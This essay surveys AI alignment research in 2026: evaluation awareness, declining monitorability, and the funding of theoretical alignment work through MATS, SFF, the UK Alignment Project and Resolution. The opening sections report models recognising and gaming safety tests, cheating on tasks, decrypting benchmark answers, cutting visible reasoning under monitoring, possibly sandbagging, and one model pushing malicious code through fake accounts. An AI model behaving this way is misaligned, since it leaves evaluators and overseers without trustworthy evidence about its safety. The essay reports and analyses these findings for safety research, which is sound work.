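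Models have quickly become better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described a wider decline in people's ability to see what AI agents are doing. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

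In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes both findings and adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Evaluators often rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested, so this awareness may become harder to detect as it becomes more common.

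Anthropic tried to measure how often a model's awareness that it might be in a test affected its behaviour, a more serious problem than awareness alone. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from a set of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the investigator had connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

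cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these percentages do not tell readers how far to discount the test results. Anthropic's system card has little on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic allows Claude to notice tests but wants it to behave the same way regardless. The useful measurement would therefore be the difference in behaviour between runs in which the model believes it is in a test and runs in which it does not.

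In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment on whether telling models that a task is part of a benchmark changes how often they cheat. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The figures also come from one task, which peralice chose because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be revealing.

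OpenAI's research suggests that the wording of that sentence may matter. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose for the evaluation made them substantially worse. The sentence in peralice's experiment revealed both the test and its purpose, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

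Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer, so evaluators cannot correct for it by assuming every model behaves better in tests by a fixed amount.

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the scenario from the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the newer models needs to know which explanation is right, but the test scores alone cannot show this.

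Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the targets of its attacks were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation.

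Tests of ability have related problems. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers instead of finding them. A high score obtained this way overstates the ability the test was meant to measure. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a configuration error had made impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's testing infrastructure from an outside service. A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test could also do badly on purpose and appear below a threshold.

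*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's study of published models, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In its spring risk report, METR had already given little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on real incidents, information about how companies train their models, and experiments on their monitoring systems. Outsiders can get most of this evidence only if companies provide it.

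## Company hiring and the preference for quickly judged results

Most safety researchers AI companies hired were newcomers, not people who had worked on agent foundations. Hiring therefore does more to explain which areas of the field grew than why agent foundations shrank. Newcomers also had a reason to choose work that others could judge quickly, because their next grant or job depended on that judgment. This put theory at a disadvantage, but there is less evidence that it determined what the largest funders paid for.

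### What companies offer

McAleese estimates that an Anthropic employee costs the company about $600,000 a year, which gives some idea of the pay. But few employees do safety work. At one of the five companies in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, safety staff make up less than 1% of the workforce.

The review also estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff across the industry do "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model until its outputs improve. That is over four times the 122 people McAleese counted in interpretability. Companies pay for this work because a model that follows instructions is also a better product. They also need evaluators to run the tests in their safety frameworks.

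Computing power and access to unreleased models make these jobs more attractive to people who run experiments than to theorists.

Companies also influence what people study before hiring them. MATS is a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The best-known company safety researchers mentor in the same group, and Anthropic runs its opening session. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. People from this group often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

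### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years, which was more than any foundation could offer alignment researchers. One of the team's approaches was scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

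Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year into its four-year project. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A year and a half later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found several safety teams at OpenAI but no named successor to Superalignment.

The move away from theory began before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Open Philanthropy had asked for projects on deep learning 21 months earlier. After the team ended, Leike, its best-known alignment researcher, went on to lead a team at Anthropic rather than return to theory.

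### Whether companies took people from agent foundations

If agent foundations had shrunk because of company hiring, theorists should have left for company jobs as safety teams expanded. At least one person roughly fits this description. Evan Hubinger, first author on "Risks from Learned Optimization", worked at MIRI and now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods.

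But MIRI's agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and it closed in 2024 because MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the research. Abram Demski, who was looking for funding after the closure, was supervising MATS fellows in agent foundations by the summer of 2026.

Agent foundations was also too small to have supplied many of the new staff. McAleese's table has 18 people in the field, including the ten at MIRI, and 222 in interpretability and evaluations. Even if all 18 had changed fields, they would have filled only 8% of those positions.

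It is harder to tell how many newcomers would have become theorists if companies had not been hiring, but Demski's description of the ideal applicant suggests that many would not. He says an applicant's fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill", so someone who scores 5 out of 10 on both is a better candidate than someone who scores 9 on one and 2 on the other. Applicants to a MATS project on monitoring and controlling AI systems instead need solid programming skills and an interest in safety. Many good engineers could do that project but not the theoretical work Demski describes.

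Some potential theorists did have trouble finding a way into theoretical work. A doctoral student in physics, commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, offered to be an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions. The student knew of no route except MATS and feared that it would lead to easier, less important work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, thought such a person could start thinking about alignment independently on $30,000 a year, a twentieth of McAleese's figure for an Anthropic employee. The student's difficulty was finding a theoretical position, not choosing between theory and a company salary.

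The hope of a company job may have affected more people than the jobs themselves. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS later followed up scholars who had stayed for an extension in spring 2024. Most had aimed to join a leading AI company, but by December MATS had found no clear case of anyone who had done so as planned. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and 17% had not found work. These percentages are consistent with a group of about 18 people, so one or two job offers would have changed the result.

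If ten people train for every job a company fills, the company influences the choice of topic of nine people it doesn't hire, as well as the one it does. People's interest in a topic can also influence where they want to work, because someone who already likes interpretability has a good reason to want to work where the best models are.

### Bengio's call to leave the companies

Some safety researchers have started to leave AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Others had already resigned with similar warnings. This time, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

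On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that one country or company must build self-improving AI before a less responsible rival does, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely. He also says he used to play down the risks himself because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless.

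Bengio concedes that there are reasons to stay, above all that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. This is a significant concession because someone who studies the internals of an unreleased model generally loses access to it by leaving. If the company then builds the next model on the same schedule with fewer careful people, the departure has made matters worse. Bengio's advice is strongest if departures slow the companies down, or if the people who leave can do something as useful elsewhere.

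Yoshua Bengio suggests LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design and does not scheme. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution also pays for alignment research outside the companies.

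None of this requires a return to agent foundations. Benton moved from safety research at a company to evaluating companies from outside, and LawZero builds systems. If many people followed Bengio's advice, companies would employ a smaller share of safety researchers, but the mix of research topics might change much less.

### Wentworth's case that the field works on what is easy

A narrow definition of fashion makes it easier to test whether fashion moved the field. Here, people follow fashion if they choose work because peers, mentors and grantmakers can judge it quickly, regardless of how important the work is.

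In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth made the best-known case that something like this had happened. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows even when people cannot check its answers. She correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy-related research. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. He gets small results, feels he is making progress and receives another grant.

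Favoring quickly judged results can shift a whole field toward easy problems even if nobody prefers those problems. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 30% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones produce enough results to continue. After three years, about 26 people are still working on easy problems and about one on hard problems.

Wentworth thinks people also turn away from hard problems by reflex. His example is a researcher who notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to an easier problem. She can then tell herself that the easier problem is a useful first step, or that future AI will solve the hard one.

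Companies are a special case in this account. A chief executive who wants to build AGI and also needs a safety strategy consults two experts. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing to build AGI, while the other's views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts the second expert's views, and the company hires people to work on them. Hiring and fashion would reinforce each other, because newcomers would also learn from the company's choice which ideas are respectable.

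Wentworth also blamed recruitment. He thought university clubs linked to effective altruism mostly brought in ordinary science and engineering students, who lacked the technical background to make progress on the hard problems. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form their own community. If he is right, companies cannot have taken many of these students from agent foundations, because few of them could have done that research.

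Wentworth's argument has a large gap, which he acknowledged. Selection favours easy problems whether or not they are the right ones, so it does not show that most of the field was working on the wrong ones. He assumed that and linked to earlier essays for the evidence.

### What his critics said

Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought quick feedback was a strength. One called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and said the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. The same commenter objected that theorists sometimes assumed unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and the world. Another replied that researchers throughout computer science study the case of unlimited computing power, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to drop the boundary assumption. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are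 an example of that effort.

A related objection is that theorists without feedback may produce good mathematics that is irrelevant to real AI and never find out. One reader quoted a 2017 post by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, which pointed out that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. Building before having a theory is less reassuring when a technology's first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

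Critics also doubted that theorists knew what the hard problems were. Theorists' lists of them differ, and Paul Christiano published 27 points, many of them disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky. One commenter argued that someone who refuses to be distracted by easy problems may therefore spend years on the wrong hard one, and guessed that this had historically done as much damage as working on easy problems.

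Wentworth also got some facts about recruitment wrong. Only about 20% of scholars in MATS's previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of accepted applicants were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course and two websites.

Wentworth's exchange with Leo Gao of OpenAI bears most directly on interpretability. Gao argued that popularity had been a poor guide to progress in AI, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale. He thought interpretability might likewise turn out to be a first step towards a solution or a dead end. Wentworth agreed that interpretability was different from most work on current models. He thought 90% of it was bad, but that the field did not especially reward bad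 work and could plausibly solve the core problems with about ten times as much time. So even the best-known critic of easy research did not think fashion alone explained the growth of interpretability.

Much of this dispute confuses two kinds of quick judgement. An experiment can quickly show that an idea is wrong, and a reviewer can quickly decide that a paper looks good. Sparse autoencoders attracted many researchers because their named features were easy to admire, and Google DeepMind later cut back its work on them because of how they compared with simple probes. Theorists are right to worry about a field that rewards work for looking good, but agent foundations has few comparable tests that could show its own researchers when to stop.

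### What MATS's topics show

Training programmes should reveal fashion early, because people choose a topic there before they have invested years in it. MATS grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its *Summer 2022* programme to 98 scholars and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS (2025). It changed its mix of topics several times along the way:

| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Closest category to agent foundations |
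|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20% of projects | About 33% of projects | No figure |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% of scholars | 18% of scholars | 8% (agent foundations) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 23% of scholars | 22% of scholars | 13% ("agency") |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The summer 2023 interpretability figure covers just the mechanistic branch, and "agency" includes research on cooperation between AI systems and on how they could learn human values. The rise from 8% to 13% may therefore come entirely from the wider category.

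Interpretability's share roughly doubled and then halved in about 18 months. Individual mentors can cause part of such a swing, since Neel Nanda alone has worked with about 60 MATS scholars. But MATS says it deliberately reduced interpretability in winter 2024–25 and increased evaluations and oversight. This was before Google DeepMind published its negative result on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, so MATS was not reacting to that result. Demand from prospective mentors doesn't explain the change either, because more of them applied in interpretability than in any other area.

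MATS published unusually detailed figures on how it chose the mentors for that cohort:

| Area | Prospective mentors | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Twelve advisors rated MATS mentor applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Applicants in agency were more likely to be accepted than those in interpretability, even though six of the advisors worked on interpretability and only one on agent foundations. Advisors simply favouring their own subjects should have produced the opposite result.

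The numbers are so small that two more acceptances would have raised the rate for agency from 40% to 53%. MATS may also have helped neglected subjects deliberately, since it paid special attention to specialist advisors when choosing mentors for those subjects. One reader complained that readers could learn little from such totals without knowing who the advisors were. MATS then named ten of the twelve. It added five more for the next cohort, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised.

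MATS has continued to include theory since then. The symposium for its ninth cohort had six posters on agency and six on evaluations. Much of the work in its current theory track needs only pen and paper. MATS describes the track as covering agent foundations, formal models of trust, the theory of interpretability, and the welfare of AI systems.

Agent foundations had a much smaller share of jobs than of training places. It made up 8% of MATS scholars in winter 2023–24, but only about 1% of the staff in McAleese's table for 2025, or 3% counting MIRI's former team. If its share of scholars had stayed at 8%, the summer 2026 MATS cohort alone would have included about ten people in agent foundations, more than McAleese found working in the area outside MIRI. The field therefore seems to have lost people mainly after training, when they needed a salary.

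Other introductions to the field gave theory less space. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* reported that BlueDot, which runs one of the most widely recommended courses in AI safety, had dropped its agent foundations module. Articles about training models on human or AI feedback made up three-fifths of its short unit on why alignment is difficult. Someone who took only this course might never learn about agent foundations.

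### Short grants and slow research

Short grants can make slow research less likely to be finished, even when funders like the work. Suppose a theorist needs ten years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time a grant ends. Six-month grants require 19 renewals, so the chance of finishing is 0.9^19, or about 14%. Two-year grants require only four, which raises the chance to about 66%.

Researchers early in their careers feel this pressure. MATS found that, at the end of its summer 2023 programme, 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. One commenter on Wentworth's essay said that almost all junior researchers had an incentive to chase papers for too long, and would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. Someone defending MATS in reply agreed that some scholars should have one or two years of funding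 without such deadlines.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described the same problem from a donor's side in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). It explains his $25,000 donation to PIBBSS, a programme that brings experienced academics from other fields into AI safety. Kidd thought the main funders had moved towards applied research, or towards basic research that was useful for policy, such as evaluations. He supported more speculative work but did not know how to evaluate it, so he preferred to rely on experts. Open Philanthropy had similarly struggled to judge MIRI in 2016.

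Kidd also described researchers he called "Connectors", who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. They can be very influential, but they take years to develop and employers rarely look for them. He thought Connectors ideally needed 12 to 24 months of training, but the main MATS programme lasted ten weeks and mostly produced people who improve existing methods.

The preference for quick results already existed in 2016, so it cannot by itself explain why the field changed after 2020. But language models increased the supply of quickly judged work, because researchers could now test many ideas on capable systems within weeks. A shift from about 2020 therefore fits the explanation that researchers followed fashion, but it also fits the view that deep learning had made theory less relevant.

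The grants help separate the two explanations. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its largest grant in 2020, although it still found the research hard to judge, and it gave deep learning as the reason for its narrower 2021 call for proposals. In 2025 it admitted that it might not recognise good proposals on agency, which is better evidence for fashion, but the same call favoured difficult mathematics about rare failures. Kidd thought that large funders were moving away from interpretability as well as agent foundations in 2024, even though interpretability produces many papers.

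Fashion, in the ordinary sense of following people one respects, may have done more harm to agent foundations. A researcher MIRI had supported wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. If so, we would expect interest to have fallen after MIRI's announcements of 2020 to 2024. Following respected people could also discourage those who had never examined the research.

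PIBBSS shows how hard it is to tell fashion from a reasonable change of mind. Kidd worried that it was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, which might attract more funding but would leave nowhere to pursue unusual ideas. Nora Ammann, who led PIBBSS until June 2024, gave a different reason for wanting more contact with experiments. After two years, Ammann was not entirely happy with PIBBSS's research and had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because no test could guide them. Ammann still wanted projects to start from theory, and thought machine-learning experiments should make up only about 10–15% of the fellowship.

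Adam Scholl asked whether such a programme would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work seemed to depend little on immediate feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, the research director of PIBBSS, thought it would have. He thought Carnot had probably learned about heat from the engines that engineers were already building, and that Shannon's theory of information had probably drawn on their communication systems in the same way.

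## Who has paid for theoretical alignment research since MIRI withdrew

After MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024, the researchers had to find their own funding. At first, they and other theorists received small amounts from individual donors and a few funds. The British government opened a much larger fund in 2025, and in July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to a new organisation, Resolution. Most of this larger funding appears to be for theory other than agent foundations.

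### Former MIRI researchers and small groups

Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make monthly payments. The top level was $50 a month, so he would have needed 200 supporters at that level to make $120,000 a year. Readers told him to ask for more, and when he added a $500 level, someone promptly signed up for it.

Demski planned to keep working on "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as safe behaviour. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper in the 2016 review was about the same problem, in which an agent has to trust a successor that may be more intelligent and whose actions it cannot predict in detail. Demski also wanted to work more openly, because MIRI's secrecy had left him somewhat burned out and he thought it slowed research by cutting off feedback.

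By January 2026 he had found funding for 2025 and 2026 and was asking for money for 2027. He had also written two papers on trust. The first treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known effects. The second allowed for the possibility of any action disrupting the agent's own reasoning, which is closer to a real machine's situation.

Other theorists got money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, including these:

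| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL | $140,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,667,000** |

These grants make up 4.9% of the round. They would pay about eight researchers for a year at $200,000 each, the figure used earlier for MIRI's team. SFF does not describe the individual researchers' projects, so this grouping is a judgement. A looser definition of theory would add $276,000 for Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how networks learn, and $220,000 for the Topos Institute. SFF recommended almost as much for MIRI in the same round as for all six recipients in the table combined.

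Eisenstat had also worked at MIRI, and Demski says most of his current hope comes from Eisenstat's theory of concepts. SFF named MIRI as the receiving charity for half of Eisenstat's grant. MIRI had turned down a similar arrangement for the whole team a year earlier.

SFF's method can help research that only a few evaluators believe in, because each evaluator estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator. PIBBSS, the programme for academics from other fields, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from a track with three evaluators. The main track, whose six evaluators included MIRI's Soares and Bourgon, recommended the other $12,000.

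Even so, small groups have to combine money from many sources. CORAL consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism. They want a mathematical theory of agents that would let people prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions. Kosoy says in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the group spent about $400,000 in a year. The money came from SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and a donor lottery, in which donors pool money and one, chosen at random, decides where it all goes. Kosoy's appeal on Manifund for a third researcher's salary raised nothing.

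### Britain's Alignment Project

AISI had funded a little theory before it set up the Alignment Project. It listed improvements to decision theory among the subjects of an earlier round of 20 projects.

The more ambitious Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million (about $20 million). By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at about $12 million. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen research areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

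Several of The Alignment Project's advisors came from theoretical fields. On its website, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln argue for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason is that a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. A safeguard that works in 999 cases out of 1,000 may be good enough against accidents, but a capable system that searches for a way around it may find the one case where the safeguard fails.

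By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI providing £5.6 million of the increase. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its own researchers are best placed to do work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. It does not claim the same advantage in conceptual and theoretical work, which suggests why it might pay outsiders to do it. It also wanted some research to remain useful if today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. OpenAI had no part in choosing the projects.

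More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then chose 60, fewer than 7.5% of the applications. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000, more than CORAL spends in a year.

### How much of the Alignment Project is theory

Public descriptions of ten awards give a rough idea of the mix of funded projects. AISI described three. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, each receiving $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The others appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

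| Researchers | Subject | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Theory |
| Ben Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerous misaligned system | Theory |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Designing interactions between people and AI | Theory |
| Zhijing Jin | Guarantees for groups of AI agents, using game theory | Theory |
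| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | What data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Mixed or unclear |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Making the results of training more predictable | Mixed or unclear |
| Linglong Kong | Whether corrective training can be a trustworthy safeguard | Mixed or unclear |
| Yonatan Kahn | How networks learn, using simulated physics data | Mixed or unclear |
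| Bei Jiang | Estimating the probability of very rare failures | Mixed or unclear |
| LawZero | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Building a system |

Four of the ten awards are mainly theoretical. If the ten were typical, about 24 of the 60 projects would be theoretical, and at the average grant size they would have received £10.8 million (about $14.5 million), almost the same as Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI. But ten awards are a small sample, and the institutions that described them did not choose them at random. Even if the sample were random, the number of theoretical projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40.

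None of the ten is clearly an agent foundations project. Van Roy's may come closest because it seeks a general mathematical model of misalignment, but it starts from a training process, which agent foundations does not. The other 50 could still include several agent foundations projects. If 12 of the 60 were agent foundations, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 9% of the time.

Most of the theory on this list applies an established academic subject to systems that people train or use. Bergemann and Morris, economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour, ask among other things what an AI system should remember, since a developer can deliberately make a machine forget something, which an employer cannot do to a person. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the usual algorithms for training a neural network will find. Silverstein and Ganguli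 are studying an alternative designed to find solutions according to a known probability distribution, and they plan to test whether it gives developers more control over the result. A specialist in the relevant subject could judge much of this work without learning a new field, which was rarely true of MIRI's papers.

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of the fund, which AISI expected to open that summer. By August The Alignment Project's website said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Members of the AISI team that ran the fund had by then left to start Resolution. Their departure may have contributed to the change, but the website gave no reason.

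ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also created Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with a related aim. Its original plan was for AI to produce proofs that a system's actions would meet safety requirements in a mathematical model of the world. People could check such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, but they would still have to decide whether the model was accurate and the requirements were right.

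### Resolution and its $160 million

Researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded Resolution in June 2026. They first called it Sequent, and *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under that name. They changed the name two weeks later after learning that a startup already used it, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was AISI's chief scientist. He had helped develop the now standard method of training language models on human ratings, and had led teams that built early language models at DeepMind. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2016 that MIRI had little experience with machine learning, an objection it could not easily make to Irving. Another founder of Resolution, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured position in mathematics to work on alignment.

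The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far. Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

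Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that it will be safe. Developers can observe how a model behaves in training and in tests, but they need to know whether it will behave the same way in long, large-scale tasks that they cannot safely try first. Resolution thinks AI companies mostly fix problems as they find them, using methods that work but whose failures are hard to predict.

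Part of the plan is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which state that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. An Open Philanthropy advisor criticised MIRI's long-run guarantees in 2016, and the same objection applies here, since a developer has to stop training at some point. Resolution also says it does not expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks. It intends to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then run experiments to find ways of training real models that come closer to meeting those assumptions.

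Its founders want several kinds of theorist in one organisation because each kind may solve only part of the problem. For example, game theory might show that two AI systems debating in front of a human judge would both do best by being honest. That result is useless if training never leads the systems to honesty, and learning theory might show whether it does. The founders think groups that exchange ideas only every six months would get few chances to combine their work if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

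### Why theory might be easier to automate

Resolution plans to have AI do much of the research. By mid-2026 AI could run experiments and do original mathematics. The founders' main example is that AI helped disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who thought that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n.

AI can produce far more research than people have time to check, so the difficulty is telling real progress from work that only looks good. *Resolution* argues that theory helps because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Researchers who use both theory and experiments have two ways to reject a false result.

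Suppose AI produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are true. Experiments let through 90% of the true results and 20% of the false ones, leaving 90 true and 180 false. Attempts to prove the remaining results then let through 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, leaving 81 true and 9 false. The share of true results rises from 10% to 90%, and people have only 90 results to read.

MIRI's 2016 budget was mostly salaries and included nothing for computing power. Resolution wants to employ the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years, but it also expects to spend heavily on running AI models that reason about mathematics. It thinks most of its possible impact depends on this automation. Before the grant, it hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if its methods worked.

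A large organisation may also have better access to the strongest models. AI companies sometimes keep a new model from the public for months, and they may share it only with outsiders whose security they trust. Resolution can spread the cost of good security over many projects, which a group of two like CORAL cannot do.

### Errors that a proof does not catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-developed argument against relying on AI for this research. It argues that AI systems doing the research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Its four authors wrote it at AISI, and two of them, Irving and Jacob Pfau, went on to found Resolution.

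Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can reliably agree on whether someone has succeeded at a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future system, has no clear standard of success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well but make systematic mistakes on others, including many in alignment research. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does something terrible, so researchers have to study substitutes and judge how much the results mean.

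Training AI on human approval could make these mistakes harder to find. Training penalises work with errors that reviewers notice and rewards work with errors they miss, so the remaining errors are the ones people are worst at spotting. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that saves a test for hidden scheming in a file named "scheming_test", which lets the model being tested recognise the test.

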